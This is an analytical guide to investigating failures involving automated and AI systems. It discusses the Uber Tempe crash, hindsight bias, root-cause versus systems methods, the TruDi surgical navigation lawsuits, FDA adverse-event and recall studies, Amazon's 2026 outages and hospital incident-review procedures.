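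The system suppressed braking for one second because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They expected the operator to take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her when it began. After that, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash completely. This was no longer possible within its limits, so it planned only to slow down gradually.

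A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the one-second delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed its limits on braking. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Uber's limits allowed braking to build up only gradually, to about three-quarters of the car's maximum. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to perhaps 30 to 35 mph. With full braking from the start, the car would have needed about 68 feet to stop and might just have stopped in time.

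**The Volvo's own safety system** could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise either system's commands if they conflicted. In a simulation by Volvo, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research got broadly similar results on a test track with a moving dummy. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems and kept the Volvo system on.

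**The operator** was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had never reprimanded her. The NTSB points to research on automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Her experience may have made looking away seem safe, but this is an inference because she denied using her phone. It would not excuse her behaviour, and Uber's training had covered the ban on phone use.

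Uber's managers had to make sure that operators did this job. They had cameras inside the cars but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. During the same period, they removed the second operator because a new tablet had simplified that person's note-taking and Uber wanted to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

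The managers also knew that people crossed roads away from marked crossings. They used motorised dummies to train operators for this, but the driving system was not designed to account for it. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in that work.

**The regulators** required little. Arizona had no special safety requirements for companies that tested with a person in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received.

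These decisions all depended on the operator. The engineers suppressed braking because she was supposed to take over. Uber disabled the Volvo system and removed her colleague, which left her as the main safeguard. Arizona set looser requirements for companies that had someone in the car, presumably because officials thought that person would keep it safe. Each decision had an understandable reason, but nobody checked whether one person could reliably do what all of them required.

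A team that asks repeated "why" questions can stop at the operator and believe it has finished. CAST prevents this by requiring the team to explain the actions of every controller in the control structure, including the managers who supervised the operator and the officials who set the rules. A team could still leave the managers out of the control structure, so someone from outside the company should check it before the analysis begins.

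### Hindsight and outcome bias

Even a thorough method can give unfair results if investigators let the outcome influence their judgement, an error known as hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, with several possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. Those he told judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

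Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision partly by its outcome. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

The Tempe video allows a similar comparison. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. Her last look down before the crash lasted about 5 seconds. The longer look was more dangerous, but nobody was crossing the road, so it had no consequences and nobody at Uber knew about it. An investigator should judge both by the same standard and ask how long the operator had been behaving this way.

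Hindsight often appears in a report as "should have", "failed to" or "could easily have". These phrases describe what did not happen without explaining what did. "The nurse failed to notice the warning" explains less than "the warning appeared in small grey text while the nurse was answering another alarm". A claim that people could have foreseen an accident needs evidence from before it happened. The NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable", and the 18 earlier violations of the phone policy are some evidence for that view.

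### Blame and the single root cause

When an automated system fails, the last person involved may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, a person who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers.

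The NTSB's report examines Uber and the regulators in detail, and the agency does not assign blame. Yet its formal "probable cause" is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Someone who reads only the first sentence of that finding could mistake the crash for an ordinary case of distracted driving. A report may mislead readers in the same way if it describes the last minute in detail and the preceding months in a paragraph, or if most of its recommendations are about discipline and retraining.

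Herzberg might have lived if the operator had been watching, if Uber had left the Volvo system on, or if a second operator had been in the car. Calling one of these factors the root cause mostly reflects where the team stopped asking questions, and it gives the organisation a reason not to address the others. A better report lists the contributing factors and gives the evidence that each one mattered, such as the braking calculation for the one-second delay.

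Changing the official method may help with some of these problems. England's National Health Service has replaced root cause analysis with "systems-based" investigations, which look at how people, tasks, equipment and the organisation interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. The researchers scored each report on eight questions, including whether it avoided blame, avoided "should have" reasoning, and treated human error as a symptom of a wider problem. The systems-based reports scored higher on these three, but with only 14 reports the differences could be due to chance.

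The clearer improvements were in involving patients and families, and in directing recommendations at the system. The new method may not be the only cause of these improvements. The trust completed 28 investigations in a year under the old rules and only seven under the new ones, so staff may have had more time for each. Under both approaches, most proposed solutions were weak administrative measures, such as a new procedure or a reminder to follow an old one.

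### How engineers learn from failures in practice

The engineers at the national space research centre described in the first section had no formal method for any of this, even though they write flight software and support about 15 space missions. One told Anandayuvaraj and colleagues that the team studied a problem to fix it, not to learn from it. Some of the ten participants saw no difference between fixing a bug and learning a lesson, and half said nobody wrote lessons down.

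Much of the centre's knowledge of past failures was therefore in people's heads. All the participants named the same senior colleague as the person to ask about a recurring problem. He recalled a distressed project manager who phoned because a satellite would not start. The colleague recognised the failure, which engineers had fixed three months earlier. That incident led to a new test process, but such improvements were rare and usually depended on one person's initiative.

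The centre had written rules, but one engineer said people seldom consulted its software guideline of 150 to 200 pages. Another said a space agency standard required teams to collect lessons but did not apply to all their projects. The same failures kept recurring, although several engineers thought coding standards, tests and peer review already prevented this. Some also believed software mistakes were easier to correct than hardware mistakes. A colleague disagreed, because approval for a software update on the space station could take six months to a year.

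### The case for simple methods

These engineers would not have welcomed a demanding method. One said that colleagues would hate anyone who added one more meeting for reflection, and another thought that even a monthly session would become tedious. A team can work through a set of "why" questions in an hour, without a specialist, while people still remember what happened. A full CAST analysis may take weeks. If it is the only method allowed, a team will probably investigate only a few serious accidents and no near misses.

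Little evidence also shows that the more elaborate methods prevent more harm. Challinor and colleagues found hardly any earlier research on whether systems-based investigations lead to better solutions than root cause analysis, and in their own comparison they did not follow patients to see whether care became safer. An investigation achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. An engineer at a car company told Anandayuvaraj and colleagues that several analyses there had found the same root cause, but that the company never prioritized fixing it.

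A sensible compromise is to use repeated "why" questions for minor failures, with a few rules to keep the team from stopping too early. The team should record more than one answer where the evidence supports it, and note the source of each. If an answer is about what a person did, the team should at least go on to ask why the action made sense to that person and why nothing else prevented the harm. It should move to AcciMap or CAST if someone died or could easily have died, if the same failure has happened before, or if the answers point to a decision by the team's own managers. In that last case, someone who does not report to those managers should lead the work.

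## Establishing whether the AI contributed

When a list of contributing factors includes an AI system, people tend to argue about that factor most, and they are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the product contained AI, others whether something the AI produced helped cause the harm, and others whether the harm would have happened without it. Investigators should answer these questions separately, because a product can contain AI that had no effect on the event, and an AI can contribute to an event that would have happened anyway.

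### Presence, contribution and difference

Investigators can usually tell from the preserved records whether AI was present and switched on, but they also need to know what it did within the product. For example, one commercial product that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan uses machine learning only to trace the arteries. It then calculates the flow with ordinary physics, so a wrong result might not come from the AI.

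Investigators find out whether the AI's output contributed by tracing it to the person or machine that acted on it. In the sepsis example, the low score can't have influenced the nurse if she never opened the patient's page, but it probably did if she opened it, read "low risk" and moved on.

An AI's output can contribute to harm even when it is correct. Between 2015 and 2021, the FDA received five reports of people who had a heart attack while a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The readings may have been right, because a heart attack doesn't always disturb the rhythm. The device was also not designed to detect heart attacks. But one of the five wrote that the reading had delayed a trip to the emergency department. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error.

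It is harder to establish whether the event would have happened without the AI, because investigators cannot observe the same circumstances without it. They can approximate that comparison in three ways, each of which can mislead.

### Running the earlier version

If the trouble began after an update, the team can run the earlier version on the saved inputs. Suppose the patient with sepsis scored 19%, just below the warning threshold of 20%, and the previous version of the model gives her 34%. (The figures in this example and the next three are invented.) The update then lowered her score enough to prevent a warning. If the previous version also gives 19%, the update did not cause the missed warning, but the model still may have, because both versions can share a weakness. To test whether the AI itself contributed, the team needs the version of the software from before the company added any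 AI.

Updates also tend to change several things at once. If the new version included a new model and a redesigned screen, the team should swap them one at a time.

### Removing the component

Some products still work with the AI switched off, so the team can replay the event both ways. If the behaviour varies from run to run, it needs many runs of each. Suppose a dosing system gives a wrong dose in 30 of 1,000 runs with its AI component and in 10 of 1,000 without it. About 10 of those 30 failures would have happened anyway, so the component made the difference in the other 20:

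share of failures due to the component = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.03 ≈ 67%

Here p₁ is the failure rate with the component and p₀ the rate without it. For a single wrong dose, the result means that the error probably would not have happened without the AI, though nobody can be sure. If the component also prevents some failures, the true share is higher than the formula gives.

A replay can't show what people would have done without the AI. If the nurse had assessed the patient without the sepsis model, she might have caught the infection or missed it. The hospital could compare this case with similar patients on nights when the model was offline. If nurses started treatment two hours after the first signs on those nights, but six hours after them in this case, the low score probably delayed treatment. But the ward may have called in extra staff during the outage, so the team should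 check that the nights were otherwise alike.

This test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the laboratory lost the patient's blood sample on the same night, and that alone would have delayed her treatment by six hours. Correcting either the low score or the lost sample would not have helped her, because the other would still have delayed treatment. Under a strict application of the test, neither counts as a cause. The report should list both and explain why correcting only one would not have been enough.

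### Comparing with code that people wrote

When the AI wrote the code, the useful comparison is with what the team's engineers would have written instead, because removing the AI's code would leave no product to test. For the insulin pump, the company could give the original request, "make a reading available as soon as the sensor reconnects", to ten engineers who have not seen the fault. If six of them also stamp the old reading with the current time, the vague request matters more than who or what carried it out. If none of them does, the model's part looks larger. Giving the same request to the same version of the model several times would also help, since it may make the mistake only occasionally.

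The company can also compare defect rates for AI-written and human-written changes, but one team rarely has enough data. Suppose 12 of 400 AI-written changes (3%) had serious defects, against 12 of 600 human-written changes (2%). The AI-written rate is 1.5 times as high, but with numbers this small, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 3.3. Engineers may also give the model the routine work and keep the difficult parts, which would make the model look better than it is. The team should therefore compare changes of similar difficulty that had similar reviews. Even a clear difference in rates would describe the company's AI-written code in general and would not explain the particular fault.

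### The TruDi navigation system

The surgical device TruDi shows how difficult these tests can be outside a laboratory. It displays the position of a surgeon's instruments inside the patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports the FDA received before and after that change.

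TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

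Those two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas, and both claim the AI contributed to their injuries. Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not verify the claims. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. It also says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

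The reports show that the device contained AI, but they don't answer the other two questions. Integra is therefore right about the reports, but they also can't show that the product was not at fault.

TruDi's design suggests where to look for a contribution from AI. According to the FDA's summary of version 3, republished by Innolitics, a pad near the patient creates a magnetic field and a sensor in the instrument's tip responds to it. The system calculates the tip's position from that response and shows it on a scan that staff have aligned with the patient's head. None of those steps necessarily involves AI. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

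Poor alignment alone could therefore lead a surgeon to the wrong place, without any contribution from the AI. Or the tip could appear in the right place on the scan while the software mislabels an artery or draws a path too close to it. To distinguish these cases, investigators could run the software on the saved scan and sensor data with and without the machine-learning features. If the tip appears in the same wrong place both times, the error lies in the tracking or the alignment. They would first have to establish which build was in the operating room. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023, after both operations, and its summary lists a three-dimensional path display among the additions but does not mention AI.

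Ralph tried to get some of this evidence before suing. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, by the Texas appeals judge Brian Walker (2024), lists the three explanations she wanted to investigate: a mistake by the surgeon, a mistake by the specialist who monitored her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation system, particularly its AI. Her lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery, and that the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The lawyer also wanted to know who had checked that the software was not making "predictive guesses" about the anatomy.

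A lower court ordered Acclarent to answer questions and hand over documents, but the appeals court reversed that order in June 2024 because Ralph had not shown why she needed the material before filing a lawsuit. The appeals court did not decide whether the AI was at fault. In February 2026, almost three years after Fernihough's operation, a federal judge in Fort Worth was still urging the two sides in what appears to be her case to settle a dispute over disclosure (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026).

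The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, which further complicates the comparison. The similar injuries could have resulted from the device, his technique or the way his team set up the equipment. Injuries in other surgeons' operations would help separate these explanations, but only if someone examined them in similar detail.

### What a ninefold rise in reports means

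The number of reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). If each report describes a separate event, the rise is far too large to be chance. But we can't infer anything from it about the risk to a patient without knowing how many operations took place and how people's reporting habits changed.

The number of reports in a year is roughly:

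reports = operations × problems per operation × reports per problem

The ninefold rise is the combined change in all three. A new device usually starts with few users, so the number of operations probably grew, although neither Acclarent nor the FDA has said by how much. Reports per problem may have grown too, because surgeons who hear about a lawsuit or recall are more likely to report problems they once ignored. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The table shows what the rise would mean under different assumptions.

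| Growth in yearly operations | Growth in reports per problem | Change in problems per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.4 times as many |
| 3 times | None | 3.1 times as many |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.6 times as many |
| 6 times | 2 times | 0.8 times as many, a fall |

All four rows fit the published figures. The manufacturer could quickly narrow this range by using sales records or device logs to find the number of operations. Reporting habits are harder to measure, but investigators could check whether reports about rival navigation systems rose in the same years.

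Even a real rise in problems per operation would not show that the AI was the cause. Less experienced surgeons may have started using TruDi, or the company may have changed other parts of it at the same time. The best comparison would be between hospitals using the old software and hospitals using the new software in the same months. For now, the rise is a good reason to investigate but only weak evidence that the AI contributed.

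### Studies of adverse event reports

Several groups have read larger sets of FDA reports to see what goes wrong with AI devices. In 2023 researchers at Macquarie University in Australia published an analysis of 266 events from 2015 to October 2021. They searched for reports on 508 devices that earlier lists had described as using AI, and kept only the devices that FDA documents or the maker's material confirmed used machine learning, which left 25. Two researchers classified each event independently and then agreed on its main cause.

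One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events. Most reports on it described mechanical problems, such as trouble with moving parts, overheating or scans that stopped halfway. Across all the devices, 82% of events involved failing to capture data or capturing bad data. The researchers attributed only 25 events (9%) to the algorithm, so it would be wrong to count most of the 266 as AI failures.

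They also found that mistakes in using the devices caused only 18 events, but 10 of those harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 events caused by the device itself. Events caused by user mistakes were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. In one case, someone planning radiotherapy from home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target, a second check missed the error, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. Eighteen events is a small sample, though, and people may report their own mistakes mainly when someone has been hurt.

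For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI devices and judged whether AI could have contributed to the reported problems. They thought it possible in 108 reports, about a quarter, and found too little information to tell in 148, about a third. Those 148 may be the most important finding, because more careful reading cannot recover details missing from the reports.

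More recently, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. That is close to Macquarie's 9% and well below Handley's 25%, but the three figures measure different things, and none is the share of failures that AI caused. The Macquarie researchers chose one main cause for each event, Handley's team asked whether AI was a possible cause, and Reuters counted mentions of software problems, which need not involve AI.

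The people who write the reports also have an interest in whether the AI is found to have contributed. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports in the Macquarie study. More recently, at least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alerts, had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the display of data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some. Medtronic may be right, but it declined to explain fully what happened in each case, so nobody outside the company can check.

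The legal scholar Glenn Cohen (2025) evaluated the reporting system using adverse events for about 950 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2023. He concluded that the system is insufficient for properly assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness, which does not mean that the devices are dangerous.

Reports like these can reveal unexpected kinds of failure, such as people mistaking a rhythm monitor for a heart attack detector, but they cannot establish a failure rate because they omit uses without problems and problems that nobody reported.

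### Studies of recalls

A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the FDA's rules, and it normally has a stated cause. It is better evidence of a defect than an adverse event report because the company has usually investigated. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), compared 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of medical devices in general. All the devices had reached the market by the FDA's usual route, in which a maker shows that a product is similar to an existing one.

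Software was the stated cause of 46% of the AI recalls and 9% of the others. This gap is unsurprising because many ordinary devices contain no software, so Chen and colleagues also looked at recalls of software-related devices, 39% of which had software as the stated cause. But they identified these recalls partly by searching for the word "software" in the stated cause, so the group included every recall with a software cause. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls, enough to change the comparison.

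The largest category, "software design", covers 68 of the AI recalls. It does not separate a model that misreads scans from a screen that freezes, so the study shows that AI devices often have software problems but not how often the AI caused them. Manufacturers also supply most of the recorded causes, and the FDA checks that their reasoning makes sense.

There were 162 recalls for 878 AI devices, or about 18 per 100, compared with about 26 per 100 for devices in general. The lower rate may not mean that AI devices are safer, because many of them were new and had had less time to go wrong.

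The age of the devices matters for another recall study too. In August 2025 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a letter in *JAMA Health Forum* linking 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But the number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can have had an early recall but not a late one. Newer devices will therefore show a high share of early recalls even if they are no worse than older ones. Manufacturers may also have tested these devices too little before selling them, but a fair comparison needs devices that have been on the market for equally long.

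### Amazon's outages in early 2026

The same three questions can help with AI-assisted programming. Amazon's shopping website is not safety-critical, but a dispute about its outages in March 2026 shows that two accounts of the same events can differ without either being false.

On 2 March Amazon customers saw incorrect delivery times, and the company lost nearly 120,000 orders. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reported that an internal review identified Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the primary contributors. Three days later a six-hour outage stopped many shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon called a meeting of its retail engineers for 10 March.

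*After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story that appeared in Ars Technica, reports that a briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and other factors. The note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Whoever removed it may have been hiding an awkward finding or correcting an early guess. An organisation can avoid this doubt by keeping its drafts and recording the reason for each change.

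Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have.

Much of this is compatible with the briefing note. An "AI-assisted change" can be one where a person writes the code after asking an AI for advice, so there may have been AI-assisted changes without any AI-written code. The periods also differ, since Amazon's statement covers outages within a single week, while the briefing note described a pattern over several months.

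Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept. By the company's own account, the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. The tool therefore contributed, even if the outdated wiki and the weak safeguards contributed more. The outage might still have happened without the tool, because the engineer might have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. Amazon could test this by giving the task to several engineers with the old wiki and no AI. Some might notice the page's date or ask a colleague, while the tool may have presented the information without any sign of its age.

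Amazon had made a similar argument about an earlier failure. In December 2025 its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, had a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to calculate costs. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported that engineers had allowed an AI coding tool called Kiro to make certain changes. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and called it "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool", according to GeekWire. This argument does not show that a person would have caused the failure, because an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before a step that the tool took at once.

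The accounts also conflict over what Amazon changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. Amazon denied it, and *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both versions. NDTV, citing Business Insider, later described a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews before deploying a change. If that requirement applies to every change, Amazon could have tightened its approvals after these outages and still truthfully denied a special rule for AI.

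Amazon has also said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data that would let others check this. Amazon would need to publish how many changes were made with and without AI, how many outages followed each kind, and some measure of how risky the changes were. A count of incidents involving AI would not be enough, because if engineers use AI for 70% of their changes, about 70% of outages will follow an AI-assisted change even if the AI makes no difference.

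## How hospitals and device makers organise the review

When a medical device fails, the hospital and the manufacturer each hold part of the evidence and run separate inquiries under their own rules. Amazon, by contrast, held nearly all the evidence about its own outages.

The sepsis example from the first section, with more invented details, shows how the two inquiries run side by side. An American hospital buys the model, a regulated medical device, from a manufacturer that supplies 60 hospitals. The model recalculates each patient's risk every hour and alerts the nurses if it reaches 20%. One night a patient scores 19%, no alert comes, and treatment starts six hours late. She survives with permanent kidney damage.

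Nobody on the ward could have seen why the score was low. Five weeks earlier, the hospital's laboratory had changed the code it uses to file results for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. The model found no result under the old code, so it filled in a typical healthy value, as its designers had intended for patients who had not been tested. With her actual lactate result, she would have scored 46%.

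| Day | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nurse files an incident report, and engineers save the records | A ward doctor phones the support desk to ask why no alert came for a patient now in intensive care |
| 2 | The patient safety manager rates the event as serious | The support desk sees that the software was running and closes the call |
| 4 | The review team meets for the first time | Nothing happens |
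| 10 | The hospital notifies the manufacturer of a serious injury | The complaints department opens a file and finds the earlier call |
| 18 | The team learns that the laboratory changed a code | Engineers see that the model had no lactate value and conclude that it worked as designed |
| 29 | The team asks whether the model uses lactate | The manufacturer reports the injury to the FDA |
| 36 | The two sides compare records and find the explanation | The two sides compare records and find the explanation |
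| 42 | The team finishes its report | A search finds the same problem at three other hospitals |

### From the staff report to clinical engineering

Missed sepsis alerts are harder to notice than false alarms because staff see nothing when the software fails to raise an alert. A nurse can report the failure only if she realises that the patient should have triggered an alert. If she blames herself for missing the signs, her report may describe late antibiotics without mentioning the software. A hospital can catch some of these cases by comparing each month's list of patients treated for sepsis with its list of alerts.

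The patient safety manager then decides how much attention to give the event. The veterans' hospitals guidebook on ACCE's website uses a category from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. A *sentinel event* is an unexpected death or serious injury, or the risk of one, and it should be investigated immediately. Serious injury includes losing a limb or a bodily function, so the patient's kidney failure qualifies.

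Many American hospitals also follow RCA2 (root cause analysis and actions), guidance that the National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015. Under RCA2, the hospital ranks events by risk, which combines how severe the harm was or could plausibly have been with how often such an event is likely to happen. Because plausible harm counts, the patient's case could still have received a full review if a doctor had noticed her condition in time.

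Clinical engineers, who look after the hospital's equipment, have no machine to lock away in this case. But the guidebook's definition of a clinical system includes servers, workstations and the software that connects them, so the engineers' job includes checking the link that carries laboratory results to the model. The best way to test it is to take this patient's results from her medical record and check that each one reached the model. If the engineers checked only that the server ran all night and that other patients' alerts got through, they could record "no fault found" even though some of her results were missing. The hospital can trace her results only if the manufacturer lets it see the model's inputs. The guidebook also covers yearly simulation training, and a drill in which an expected alert never appears would show whether anyone knows how to get those inputs.

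### The review team

An RCA2 team has four to six people. Some know the kind of work involved, and at least one is unfamiliar with it and can ask basic questions. Ideally, the team also includes a patient representative with no connection to the event. The team interviews the nurse and doctors who treated the patient, as well as the patient and her family, but none of them serve on it. People involved in the event may steer the findings towards defending or blaming themselves, and their colleagues may hold back in front of them.

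With an AI alert, the same reasoning applies to some people who were not on the ward, including the doctor who persuaded the hospital to buy the model, the members of the committee that set the threshold, and the manufacturer's engineers. RCA2 was not written with such systems in mind, so a hospital would have to add this rule itself. The team also needs someone who understands how data reach the model. In the invented case, the team learns of the new laboratory code only because one member thinks to ask the laboratory manager what has changed recently.

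Under RCA2, the team should start within 72 hours of the hospital recognising that it needs a review, and finish in 30 to 45 days. An early start matters most for the interviews, because people's memories fade and they begin to adopt one another's accounts. The end date is harder to meet when the team needs information from a supplier to explain the failure. A team that is still waiting for the model's logs on day 45 can publish what it knows, but it should list the unanswered question and name someone to pursue it.

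The team interviews people one at a time and tells them that it wants to understand the event and will play no part in discipline. It refers cases of criminal acts, patient abuse, drug or alcohol misuse by staff and deliberately unsafe acts to a separate process. The veterans' guidebook similarly assigns intentionally unsafe acts to administrative action instead of root cause analysis. But the team's promise doesn't stop a court from asking for the interview notes.

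### Legal confidentiality and its cost

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, an American hospital can prepare its analysis of a failure for a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects and studies such analyses from many hospitals. In most circumstances, the patient's lawyers then can't obtain the analysis or the interview notes for use in court. The protection does not extend to the patient's medical record, the device's original logs or the reports that the hospital must make by law.

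The argument for this secrecy is that it makes people speak more frankly and hospitals look harder for their own mistakes. In a 2019 survey by the inspector general of the federal health department, more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and most of those said its feedback had helped prevent further events. These answers are the hospitals' own opinions of a service they chose, and they do not show how much the hospitals would have reported without the protection.

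The disadvantage of this arrangement is that the other 59 hospitals that use the sepsis alert can't read the analysis, and neither can researchers. A patient safety organisation is allowed to publish warnings that identify nobody, but it can recognise a pattern only if several of its members report similar events, and hospitals with the same software may belong to different organisations. The previous section described a study in which a third of FDA reports on AI devices had too little information to judge whether AI could have contributed to the event. Confidential files may contain good explanations for some of those events.

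Hospitals may also keep more secret than they need to. The Act allows a hospital to disclose protected material about a medical device to the FDA and to the device's manufacturer. A cautious lawyer may still advise against it, since the manufacturer could end up opposing the hospital in a lawsuit. The hospital can keep two documents instead, one to share, with a plain record of the score, the inputs and the laboratory's change, and a confidential one with the interviews and the team's opinions.

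### Choosing what to investigate in England

England's National Health Service once required an investigation of every serious incident. Challinor and colleagues describe the procedure, which began with a review within 72 hours. An internal investigation followed, with outside reviewers for more complex cases, and a comprehensive report was due within 60 working days. Critics complained that the procedure had created an industry of investigations with little evidence that they worked.

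The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England launched in 2020, lets each organisation choose most of what it investigates in depth. National rules still require organisations to investigate some events, such as deaths that were probably due to problems in care. For the rest, each organisation sets priorities in a local plan and can use a quicker method, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved. The aim is to investigate fewer events more thoroughly and use the time saved to make improvements.

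Under this framework, the hospital might not fully investigate the case of the patient with the silent alert. It probably would if its plan lists late treatment of sepsis as a priority. If it already has a programme to improve sepsis care, it might decide that another investigation would add little, and the laboratory code would stay wrong. Plans draw heavily on past incidents, so they can miss new kinds of failure. A hospital that has recently installed an AI system could reserve a few investigations a year for events in which the system was running, whether or not anyone suspects that it contributed.

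Challinor and colleagues examined what changed when one mental health trust adopted the framework in 2023. They compared seven older root-cause reports with seven newer systems-based ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for involving the people affected rose from 0.86 to 2, and the score for taking a systems approach rose from 1.14 to 2. But the scoring tool was designed for the new kind of report, which put the old ones at a disadvantage. The incidents also differed, since all seven newer reports were about non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the older ones included a medication error and an act of aggression.

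The recommendations changed less than the scores suggest. The newer reports made about 19 recommendations each and the older ones about 8, but the most common type in both groups was a reminder to follow an existing policy or standard. In the newer reports, 48 of the 136 recommendations (35%) were to check or improve staff performance, compared with 13 of the 57 (23%) in the older ones. The older reports had six recommendations to change staffing, the physical surroundings or funding arrangements, and the newer reports had none. A few unusual reports could account for these differences, but investigators at this trust seem to have learned to describe incidents as system failures while mostly asking staff to behave differently.

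Challinor and colleagues suggest that investigators too often compare events with written procedures and pay too little attention to how people actually work. An investigator who starts from the procedure sees that a nurse did not reassess her patient, and recommends a reminder. One who spends a night on the ward might find that nurses have too many patients to check them all, so they use the green label to decide whom to check first.

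### The manufacturer's complaint file

Since February 2026, US quality management rules for device manufacturers have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Its definition of a complaint includes any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a product on the market falls short in quality, usability, safety or performance. The ward doctor's phone call on day 1 therefore counts as a complaint, although he only asked a question. The support desk treated it as a technical query and lost more than a week. Manufacturers can make this mistake less likely by having support staff ask on every call whether the problem could have affected a patient.

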